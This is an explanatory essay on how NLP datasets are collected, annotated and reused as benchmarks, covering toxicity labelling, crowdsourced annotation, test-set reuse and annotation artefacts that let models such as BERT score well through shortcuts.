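# How NLP Datasets Are Built, Documented and Reused, and the Scrutiny of the Tools That Measure Language

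## What datasets, labels, metrics and benchmarks are

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for handling human language, such as translation programs, spam filters and chatbots. Most of these systems learn from examples, and researchers test most of them on further examples. A dataset is a collection of such examples, usually texts with labels, that people use to train or test a system. Since the 2010s, some researchers have studied the datasets themselves. They examine how people collect, label, document and reuse texts, and whether the resulting scores support the claims of progress based on them. More recently, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scrutiny to the software that labels, filters and scores text.

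Making a dataset involves choices that people who later download it can easily miss. The history of a single comment from a news site shows where those choices occur.

### One comment, from website to score

Some time between 2015 and 2017, a reader of an English-language news site posted a comment containing the line "Who would read a book by a woman." The site was one of about fifty that used a commenting plugin called Civil Comments. When Civil Comments shut down in 2017, it released its public comments as an open archive for researchers, according to the *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. The plugin's makers made the first choices about the dataset when they decided to publish the archive and leave out user identities. Their customer base had already determined which sites' readers would represent people arguing online.

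Researchers who select their own texts also face the problem that most comments are harmless. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built a dataset of personal attacks from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Only 0.9% of the comments they drew at random were attacks, too few to train a classifier on. They therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, five from around each block, and 16.9% of those were attacks. In the combined set of 115,737 comments, 11.7% were attacks, thirteen times the rate in the random sample. That figure depends on how the comments were sampled and does not estimate the rate of abuse on Wikipedia.

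The next step is annotation, which means adding labels, judgments or new text to data by following instructions. The instructions for the news-site archive came from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that also built a toxicity classifier, the Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, by Jigsaw researchers Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), reports that crowd workers rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Ten people judged each comment, and more than a hundred judged some, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

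Dataset builders choose how to word the question they ask annotators. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several versions on 1,000 Wikipedia comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. That is a sensible rule, but the question with the most agreement may not be the one that best captures a personal attack.

Labels also depend on who assigns them. On the Wikipedia project, annotators first had to pass a ten-question test, and anyone who fell below 70% on test questions lost access to the task. This removed roughly the worst 2% of contributors. The screening presumably caught careless people, but because the researchers had devised the test, it could also exclude people who sincerely disagreed with them about what an attack is. Such disagreement is systematic. Sap and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) that more conservative annotators, and those who scored high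 on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The dataset card for the news-site comments has only a placeholder asking for more information under the heading "Who are the annotators?"

After several people have judged the comment about women's books, researchers combine their answers into a gold label, the label that counts as correct when they score a system. Jigsaw published the fraction of annotators who found each comment toxic, which was 0.83 for this one. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) needed a yes-or-no label and set the threshold at 0.5, which made the comment "toxic". A threshold of 0.9 would have made it "non-toxic" with the same votes.

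Cut-offs like this can change a dataset a great deal. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, by following its original method. The new collection had different statistical properties, mostly because of how the rebuilders combined several people's answers into one label, and different thresholds for agreement produced vastly different datasets. Paullada and colleagues conclude that a gold label records an interpretation, which researchers often mistake for a fact about the world.

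A dataset can also keep the full split of annotators' opinions instead of reducing it to a single label. If seven annotators in ten see an attack, a majority vote records "attack" and discards the other three judgments. Wulczyn and colleagues compared classifiers trained on majority votes with classifiers trained on the full split. Those trained on the full split did better, even at predicting the majority vote, which the researchers single out as the interesting result.

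The archive's usual version splits the comments into a training set of 1,804,874 and validation and test sets of 97,320 each. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to datasets, compares training data to a student's study guide and validation data to practice tests; the test set is then the exam, which the system must not see beforehand. From the training set, the classifier learns which features of a text go with which label. Wulczyn and colleagues used short sequences of letters as features, which work well with creative spelling. The trained classifier gives any new text a score between 0 and 1.

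Users can't interpret that score without knowing which labels the developers used to train the classifier. If they trained it on the fraction of annotators who objected, 0.7 is a prediction that 70% of annotators would object. If they trained it on majority votes, 0.7 is a 70% probability that most annotators would object.

A trained classifier can replace annotators. Wulczyn and colleagues found that theirs predicted people's judgments about as well as three pooled crowd workers did, and they ran it on all 63 million comments in Wikipedia's discussions. Other researchers use toxicity classifiers to evaluate chatbots. They score a chatbot's replies, choose a threshold and report the share of replies above it. For years most of them used the Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues note that the most popular open alternative, Detoxify, is trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions,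 which includes the news-site archive. A developer who tests a new chatbot with Detoxify therefore relies indirectly on how unidentified people judged remarks about women's books in 2017.

### Tasks, metrics and benchmarks

In *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), David Schlangen defines a language task as a mapping, L, from inputs to outputs, where the inputs, the outputs or both contain natural language. He distinguishes two ways to define the mapping. An intensional definition describes it, for example as deciding whether a given comment is toxic. Such descriptions are usually informal and rely on concepts, like "toxic", that they don't define. An extensional definition lists example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), assuming that y = L(x) for every pair. Here one x is the comment about women's books, and its y is "toxic".

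That assumption matters because a classifier is usually trained only on the pairs, not on the description. If the annotators understood "toxic" differently from the person who wrote the definition, the classifier learns the annotators' version.

Schlangen returned to the distinction in *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), complaining that one group publishes a dataset, others improve on the first scores, and the field moves on, typically without anyone explaining why the better scores are progress, or progress towards what. Paullada and colleagues, following Schlangen, allow two answers. The first is that the task matches a practical use, as toxicity detection matches the work of a moderator. The dataset then has to resemble the data the system will handle in use. A set with 11.7% attacks, for example, does not resemble Wikipedia. The second is that the task stands for some human ability, such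 as understanding what one reads. This answer needs more defence, because researchers have to show that success depends on abilities that can be defined separately from the task and that carry over to other tasks.

A metric summarizes a system's performance as a single number. Accuracy, the share of comments a classifier labels correctly, is nearly useless for the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues released. Only 8% of them count as toxic, so a program that labeled every comment "not toxic" would be 92% accurate. Borkan and colleagues based their main metrics on the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The program that labels everything "not toxic" gives every comment the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

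*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of a dataset and a metric that represents some task or set of abilities and is "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework" for comparing methods. The news-site comments began as an archive and became a benchmark through this shared use, as Jigsaw ran a public competition on them and other teams reported results on the same data.

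### Constructs, reliability and validity

Measuring a comment's toxicity requires theory, unlike counting its words, and Hartmann and colleagues borrow the vocabulary for this from the social sciences. In everyday talk, toxicity is a loose and disputed concept. It becomes a construct once somebody gives it an explicit definition, such as Jigsaw's. Operationalisation turns that definition into a procedure that yields labels or scores, for example a question with four possible answers. A measurement instrument is anything that then turns texts into labels or scores, such as the annotation scheme, the classifier, or a test set together with its metric.

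Errors can enter at each step. For example, Jigsaw's published definition calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. The scheme therefore counts an insult as toxic even if it would drive nobody away, but users of the classifier read the stricter published definition.

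Reliability concerns whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, such as whether ten other annotators would also have called the comment toxic. Researchers usually assess it through inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. On one common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wulczyn and colleagues got 0.45, which they describe as in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. The figure is low, but it describes individual annotators, and pooling their judgments gives a more stable result. The same researchers found little improvement beyond ten judgments per comment. Pooling does not remove the disagreement between annotators, however. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew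 some disagreement from the participants.

A measurement has construct validity if it captures the construct it is supposed to capture. An instrument can lack construct validity and still be perfectly repeatable. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Jigsaw's classifier on simple artificial sentences, some plainly toxic and some plainly harmless. When they paired harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" with toxic sentences from the rest of the set, the classifier rated the toxic sentence as more toxic only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. It would have given the same scores if run again, because it was responding to a word that often appears near abuse. A later version, trained on data that Jigsaw had adjusted for this, reached 91%. Finding the fault took a test built for the purpose, and Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, quoted by Raji and colleagues, know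 of "no simple test" that would settle whether a benchmark is valid.

### When a tool becomes infrastructure

Few people who use a benchmark or a classifier go back over all this, and sociologists of technology have an explanation. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, ask when something is an infrastructure, rather than what an infrastructure is. In their account, an object becomes infrastructure for particular people, in practice, as their activities come to depend on it, and no object is infrastructure by nature. Bowker and colleagues (2010) count protocols and standards as infrastructure, along with roads and pipes. People stop noticing infrastructure that works, and tend to notice it again when it breaks.

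Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bringing the People Back In* that once a dataset is established enough to support daily research, its users lose sight of the decisions that went into it and treat it as a neutral object. How visible those decisions are depends on a person's role. A researcher sees one entry in a column of numbers where, five years earlier, an annotator made a judgment about an unpleasant remark.

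Hartmann and colleagues make the same argument about instruments. A field's measurement infrastructure consists of the instruments its researchers share and rely on, and the people and institutions that maintain them. In NLP, companies do much of this maintenance, and Google's decision to close the Perspective API at the end of 2026 made researchers' dependence on them hard to overlook.

Researchers study whether the datasets are sound and whether the tools that produce the labels and scores are sound. Critics of datasets have mostly worked on the first question. Hartmann and colleagues want the second to get equal attention, because the tools are built from datasets and then help to make new datasets.

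## How shared test sets became the measure of progress, 1980s to 2015

Researchers began judging most language systems by their scores on shared data in the late 1980s, largely because funders pressed them to. Money had been easy to get during the AI boom of the 1970s. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a pyramid system in which researchers declared the problems in their last proposal solved and asked for money to work on harder ones. When Kenneth Church took up part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on) in the 1980s, people told him that it and everything else in syntax had been solved, although most of the field knew this was untrue and didn't say so.

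By the mid-1980s, many agencies and companies hesitated to fund AI research because it had often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, restarted funding in 1986 with a proposal to measure everything. Church and Hestness doubt that any other kind of programme could have won US funding at the time. Few people liked the idea at first. Sceptical buyers of the technology said that measuring water would not turn it into gasoline, and researchers compared the programme to first grade, with somebody telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over.

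### The common-task method

Under Wayne's arrangement, every team works on the same task. The organisers hand out training data, keep back a test set, and announce in advance how they will score the results. On a fixed date each team runs its system on the test set, and everyone meets to compare scores. They repeat the process, usually within a year and often with a harder task.

Speech recognition came first. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, to create and maintain the shared data. One early result was TIMIT, a set of recordings first released on CD-ROM in December 1988. A later release already had the split into training and test data that is now standard. TIMIT contains about five hours of speech from 630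 people, who read ten sentences each. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white, so Hardt and Recht are not surprised that early speech recognisers had large demographic and racial biases.

The method soon spread to written language. Wayne's 1991 note, *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, describes the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), where systems read a text and filled in a database template with the facts they found. The 1989 round used US Navy messages, and the 1991 round used news reports. From the early 1990s, DARPA and NIST also ran the Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC) for search systems. Each team received the same documents and search requests and returned a ranked list for each request. Assessors judged the relevance of documents that the systems had found, so they did not have to read the whole collection.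 The main measures were precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that a system returns.

Wayne's written-language programme also paid for building corpora. Its grantees included the University of Pennsylvania, which built the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators marked the grammatical structure. The Treebank became the usual benchmark for parsers, programs that work out that structure automatically. A researcher with a copy could train and test a parser and compare its score with published ones without entering a contest.

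### The case for benchmarks

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) criticise this way of working in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, but they first set out its advantages, including a lower cost of entry. A rich institution pays once to collect and label the data, and everyone else can use them. Wayne's programmes drew in groups that DARPA did not pay, such as AT&T, which volunteered for the speech tests. Koch and colleagues add that building the models is still expensive, so sharing saves money only on the data.

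Shared data also make results easy to compare, which helps when researchers disagree about whose method works. Hardt and Recht describe a much older dataset, 1,800 handwritten letters and digits that Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky collected at Bell Labs from 50 writers. They reported that they could not reproduce the results of a rival method by Woody Bledsoe. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe trained his system on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other 10 and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at another company, used the same split and got 41.7% wrong, and a later team at the Stanford Research Institute reduced the error to 31.7%. Human readers got 15.7% wrong, which showed how much the systems could still improve.

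Benchmarks also reduced the field's dependence on reviewers. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to the others. In information retrieval, which had used shared tests since the 1960s, a paper with good results did well whichever school it came from. Computational linguists followed, and evaluation sections went from unusual in the early 1990s to standard ten years later.

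The last advantage is speed. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour, because they could see from the score at once whether a change had helped. Machine translation researchers automated the process. They had agreed on a metric called BLEU, which compares a system's output with several human translations, and in 2003 Franz Och had a computer adjust a translation system to raise its score. Church and Hestness report that this worked remarkably well, though one would have expected it to produce bad translations with high scores.

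Koch and colleagues credit these advantages with turning machine learning into a "rapid discovery science". They also note that the field came to rely less on peer review, qualitative evaluation and fitting results into a theory. Whether that change was good for the field depends on whether the scores measured the right thing.

### Why reused test sets held up

Statisticians also worried about designers reusing test sets. A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a system's performance only if the system's designers have not used it to make choices. In practice they test a model, look at the score, change the model and test again, and popular test sets go through tens of thousands of such evaluations.

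Hardt and Recht work out how far reusing a test set can distort scores. If a team fixes k models in advance and tests them on n fresh examples, the scores will be off by at most about √(log k / n), up to a constant factor, so one test set can serve for many models. If each new model can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach about √(k/n), which is exponentially worse in k.

Their proof starts with many classifiers that guess at random on a yes-or-no task. Those that happen to get more than half of the test set right then vote on every example. With 1,000 guessers and 10,000 test examples, the best single guesser would score a little under 52%, but the vote would score about 57%. On new data, the vote would be right half the time.

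If researchers had unknowingly overfitted their models to shared test sets, much of the progress on benchmarks would be an illusion. Several teams tested this with image datasets. They followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled images, and ran models from many different years on them. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 50,000 test images that had dropped out of circulation. Every model did worse on the new data, often substantially, but models that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one. Overfitting did not hurt the newest models most, as would be expected if it explained their progress, since there had been more chances to tune them to the old test set.

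Hardt and Recht offer two explanations, which they consider partial. First, models resemble one another more than random guessers do because they mostly get the same easy examples right, which leaves less room for luck. Second, researchers tend to publish only when they clearly beat the previous best, so small lucky gains have little influence on what others try next. A leaderboard can enforce this by announcing a new score only if it beats the old record by a set margin. Hardt and Recht prove that, for k models and n test examples, the error in the top score then stays below about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows as more models enter.

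This is good evidence that the rankings were real, at least for images, but much weaker evidence for the scores themselves, which fell on a careful copy of the same test. Part of that drop may come from how the rebuilders of ImageNet combined people's votes, as Paullada and colleagues describe in their survey. Even so, users can't learn from the leaderboard how often a system will fail. Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, saw a large gap between how systems did in academic contests and on the sponsors' real tasks, and Church and Hestness call it "Godfrey's gap".

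### Evaluation without users

Researchers have criticised benchmarks almost since they began using them. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing machine learning datasets online. In 1995, at a workshop Aha had organised, Lorenza Saitta said the collection let researchers publish dull papers about tiny improvements.

Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of information retrieval at Cambridge, concluded in a review with Galliers, *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (Galliers and Spärck Jones, 1993), that the field's evaluation methods needed much more development. Eight years later, in *Automatic language and information processing* (Sparck Jones, 2001), she argued that the DARPA evaluations had cut systems off from the people who use them.

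Her example from TREC is a person looking for documents on modern laser printing. One system ranks a document about lasers, with a paragraph on printing, fifth and a document about printing, with a very similar paragraph on lasers, tenth. Another system reverses their order. Both documents count as relevant, so the two systems have the same score after ten results. But what the reader learns from the first document affects how useful the second one is. TREC assessors judged documents outside any actual search, so the score could not reflect this.

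She made a similar point about speech. The standard metric, word error rate, counts the words that a system inserts, drops or gets wrong. If the transcript is used only to search recordings, the search system will discard word order and words like "the" anyway, so many of those errors are harmless. In a flight-booking dialogue, a system that mishears part of a request can ask a follow-up question and may finish in the same number of turns as one that heard everything. Translation is even harder to score, because it has no single correct output to count errors against.

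Sparck Jones credited laboratory tests with a large improvement in speech recognition and thought they had helped to produce solid basic methods for search. She did not want to abolish them, but their success was part of her argument for moving on. Search precision had levelled off at 30% to 40% in ordinary conditions, and even laborious manual work on the queries raised it only to about 50%. Another small gain in the score was therefore probably worth less than finding out what searchers were trying to do.

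She was right to say that researchers needed to check whether a better score meant a better tool, and her examples show how that assumption can fail. But the studies with real users that she proposed are hard to compare across laboratories and too slow to run every hour. Benchmarks had spread because they avoided these problems.

### From trained annotators to crowdworkers

Shared tests need gold labels, and for years trained annotators supplied most of them. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) point out in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* that projects such as the Penn Treebank were extremely expensive and took a very large number of working hours. The shortage of labelled data was holding back work on many tasks. Amazon had meanwhile opened Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post small tasks and anonymous workers do them for small sums. Powerset, a San Francisco start-up,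 used it to make training data for a search engine and was the site's biggest customer for more than a year, according to a blog post by Rob (2011).

Snow and colleagues tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could replace experts. They chose five tasks that already had expert labels and collected ten judgments per item from the workers. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Individual workers did worse than the experts. The researchers then averaged the ratings of two or more workers and compared each average with the experts' ratings. On average, four workers matched one expert, but the number varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger and sadness, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear.

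These 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. All five tasks together produced 21,690 labels for $25.82.

Crowd workers did very well on some tasks. In one, they decided whether "president" in a sentence meant the head of a company, the US president or another country's leader. Their majority vote differed from the gold label in one of 177 cases, a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, in which experts had mislabeled him as the head of a company. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten workers together reached 89.7% accuracy, slightly below the 91% to 96% agreement reported for experts.

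Snow and colleagues also weighted votes by each worker's reliability, which they estimated from examples that experts had labelled. Each vote had the weight log[P(vote | true answer is yes) / P(vote | true answer is no)]. A vote from a worker who guesses has a weight of zero, and a vote from one who is usually wrong counts towards the opposite answer. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, one worker who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. On the sentence task, weighting the same votes in this way raised accuracy by about four percentage points on average.

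Cheap labels made much larger datasets possible. ImageNet's creators collected candidate photographs by searching Flickr and had Mechanical Turk workers check whether each one showed the intended subject. Hardt and Recht put their number at about 49,000 workers, from 167 countries. In 2012 a neural network beat all its rivals by a wide margin on a benchmark drawn from ImageNet, which helped start the deep learning boom.

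### What the low price paid for

By November 2010, at least 86 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics had used Mechanical Turk. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, objected to how proudly researchers mentioned the price. Workers earned less than two dollars an hour on average, had no union, and had no guarantee that a requester would pay for work done properly.

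Fort and colleagues used surveys to show that about 20% of workers relied on the site as their main source of income, and that this group did more than a third of the tasks. Many researchers had assumed that the workers were students or parents at home passing the time. Over 500,000 people had registered, but Fort and colleagues estimated that between 3,000 and 8,600 of them did 80% of the work. That estimate rests on rough corrections to incomplete figures, though even a large error would leave the active group far smaller than the registered one.

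Researchers also disputed the quality of crowd workers' annotations. Snow's workers had chosen among three senses of one word. In another study, where words had an average of 9.5 senses, a few trained annotators did better than a larger number of untrained workers. In a third, non-experts who judged automatic summaries failed to reproduce the experts' ranking of the systems. These results are consistent with Snow's if crowds do well on simple questions and badly on hard ones. But researchers risked applying the ratio of four non-experts to one expert, which came from rating headlines, to annotation tasks in general.

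Fort and colleagues thought that low pay and poor quality reinforced each other. Requesters can't easily tell careful workers from cheats, and they fear that higher pay will attract more cheats, so they offer little. Careful workers then leave. Fort and colleagues also predicted that funding agencies would start to treat Mechanical Turk prices as normal, and that projects with trained annotators would struggle to get money. They had no data on this yet, but the incentive is clear because applicants can promise ten times as many labels in a cheaper proposal.

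### One correct label, or several

Snow and colleagues judged crowd workers' labels by how well they matched experts' labels. Aroyo and Welty (2015) questioned that standard in *Truth Is a Lie*, which lists seven beliefs about annotation that they call myths: each example has one correct reading, disagreement is a defect, detailed guidelines help, one annotator per example is enough, experts label better, all examples count equally, and labels stay valid forever.

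Aroyo and Welty's evidence comes mostly from medical sentences in which annotators had to name the relation between two terms. One sentence says that DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. Annotators split over whether it says that antibiotics treat typhus, which a reader can infer but the sentence never states. Nobody disagreed about another sentence, which calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is useful information about how clear a sentence is. A single gold label hides that information, so a system loses as many points for missing the unclear sentence as for missing the clear one.

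Stricter guidelines can remove disagreement without making the labels better. The guidelines for one US government evaluation, which took more than a year to write, required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Annotators therefore had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington even though the sentence was about her going somewhere else to escape it.

To keep the disagreement, Aroyo and Welty had many workers read each sentence and recorded how many chose each relation. Because they wanted the full distribution of answers rather than the good average Snow wanted, they needed far more than Snow's four workers. The distribution took at least 15 workers per sentence to stabilize. In ordinary projects at the time, most examples, often more than 90%, had only one annotator.

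Their case against experts is weaker than it first appears. Across twelve relations, the crowd's accuracy averaged 0.81 and the medical experts' 0.79, but the crowd led only because of one vaguely defined relation, "associated with", on which it scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without that relation, the experts lead by about 0.84 to 0.80. The experts did mistakenly mark some relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express.

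Some questions, such as the one about the Egyptian president, do have a single answer. Aroyo and Welty also accept that some disagreement is only carelessness, and they flag workers who regularly disagree with everyone else. Their broader argument has been slow to change practice. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025, argue that the field still treats disagreement among annotators as noise.

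## Benchmarks that could be solved by shortcuts, 2016 to 2020

The workers Snow hired in 2008 judged existing texts. By 2015, dataset builders were also paying crowd workers to write new ones, and the workers' writing habits revealed many of the answers.

Researchers first studied such shortcuts closely in natural language inference (NLI). An NLI system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In 2017, Yoav Goldberg suggested that solving this task perfectly would require human-level understanding of language (quoted in Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*).

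The Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI), from 2015, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are photo captions. For each caption, a worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock. The neutral one was that she sold the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for any of them.

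### Deleting the premise

The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a system that sees only the hypothesis should have little information for predicting it. Researchers check this with a partial-input baseline. As *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes it, the researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. The natural comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common label, which is 34.3% on SNLI.

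Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested a simple classifier in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. It used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis, and it got 67.0% of SNLI right without seeing the premise. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls, it got 53.9% right on genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35% on MultiNLI.

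Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that read only the hypothesis, and it got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They also tried eight other NLI datasets. The hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten, and on one of them its 86.6% was better than the best published result for systems that read both sentences. The largest gains relative to the baseline came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two of the ten for which people had written the hypotheses from scratch.

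An example with invented numbers shows how a model can do this. Suppose the three labels are equally common, and the word "nobody" appears in 60 contradictions and 10 other hypotheses. The probability of a label l given a word w is

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

which here is 60/70. A model that guesses "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody" is right 86% of the time on those 70 hypotheses, against 33% by chance. A single word covers few examples, but a classifier can combine weak evidence from thousands of words.

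Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts, meaning traces of how people produced the data that let a model guess the label without doing the task. In SNLI, "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, the last because being asleep rules out almost any activity. "Cat" did too, probably because many of the captions were about dogs. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, because workers had replaced specific words such as "dog", "guitar" and "beach" with more general ones. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, with a median length of nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

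The instructions may have caused some of this. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick and pets sitting on a couch. Workers who imitated these answers would have produced several of the patterns that the classifier later used.

An artefact doesn't make any single example wrong. Feng and colleagues point out that a person who checks examples one by one can't see it, because it exists only across the whole dataset.

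### Other benchmarks with the same problem

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, examined tests in which a system answers a question about a passage. They scrambled either the questions or the passages and retrained existing models. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of computer-generated stories and questions, models without a usable question still got more than half the answers right. On one task, a model reached 91% without the passage and 93% with it.

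The Children's Book Test asks for a word missing from a sentence and gives the 20 preceding sentences as context. One model predicted missing verbs better without the context (55.7%) than with it (52.5%), partly because the model was weak. On missing names, a stronger model scored 74.9% with the context and 50.6% without it, so the context helped, though less than the benchmark's users would have assumed.

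Not every dataset had this flaw. On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia paragraph, a model scored 79.1 with the full input, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. A dataset of CNN news stories also did fairly well on these checks, perhaps because its makers had replaced people's names with anonymous markers, so models could not rely on what they had learned about those people. The checks are easy to run, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that researchers skip them because a new dataset is easier to publish without unflattering results.

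*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a striking failure in a benchmark that tests argument comprehension. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the system must choose which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The options are "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google".

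BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, got 77% in its best run, while people without training averaged about 80%. Niven and Kao did not believe that BERT knew enough about search engines and monopolies to deserve its score, so they looked for a simpler explanation. In 64% of the examples, only one of the two statements contained the word "not", and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. When they trained BERT on the statements alone, without the claim or reason, its best run reached 71%.

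Niven and Kao then added a copy of every example with the claim negated, which makes the other statement the right answer. Each statement is now right once and wrong once, so a model that uses only the statements gets exactly half the examples right. BERT, trained on the original data, got at most 53% on this mirrored test. They conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. This conclusion is fair for these trained models, but they had only 1,210 training examples.

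### Learning the annotator

A few workers usually write most of a dataset, just as Fort and colleagues had found that a small share of Mechanical Turk's users did most of its work. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tests whether models learn these workers' habits, using MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. One worker had written 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA.

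First they added each writer's ID to the input. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and by less than two points on the other datasets. BERT could often identify the writer of a CommonsenseQA question, at least for the five most productive writers. Finally, they tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups of new writers than on a random split of the same size, by up to 23 points.

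Geva and colleagues tested whether the most productive writers' questions were simply harder by moving 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training set. On both multiple-choice datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, though it should have changed little if the questions were just hard. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, probably because that dataset is far larger and spreads the writing more evenly among writers. The researchers recommend taking training and test examples from different people.

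### Whether models use the shortcut

A high score on partial input proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the full input uses it. To test whether full models did, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models got 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. They took this gap as evidence that the models relied heavily on artefacts. But a model that used exactly the same clues as the classifier would have got every hard example wrong, so the 72.7% is also evidence that the model was using the premise.

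In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether NLI models ignore context. They compare the models to a student who learns from examples that give away the answers. A student who sees only half of each problem has to use the giveaways, but one who sees the whole problem may still learn to solve it properly.

The researchers took 300 SNLI examples that simple models could mostly get right using shortcuts, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, in which she walked an ox through a green field. It no longer contradicts the new premise, in which she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara. A model that relies on the hypothesis alone would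 give the same answer as before and be wrong.

RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT trained on the ordinary data, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, but 42% for neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) objects that editing by hand had limited them to one model and two datasets, and finds that full-input models may still rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data. This fits the earlier results, in which BERT ignored the arguments in a dataset with about a thousand training examples, while RoBERTa mostly used the premises in one with half a million.

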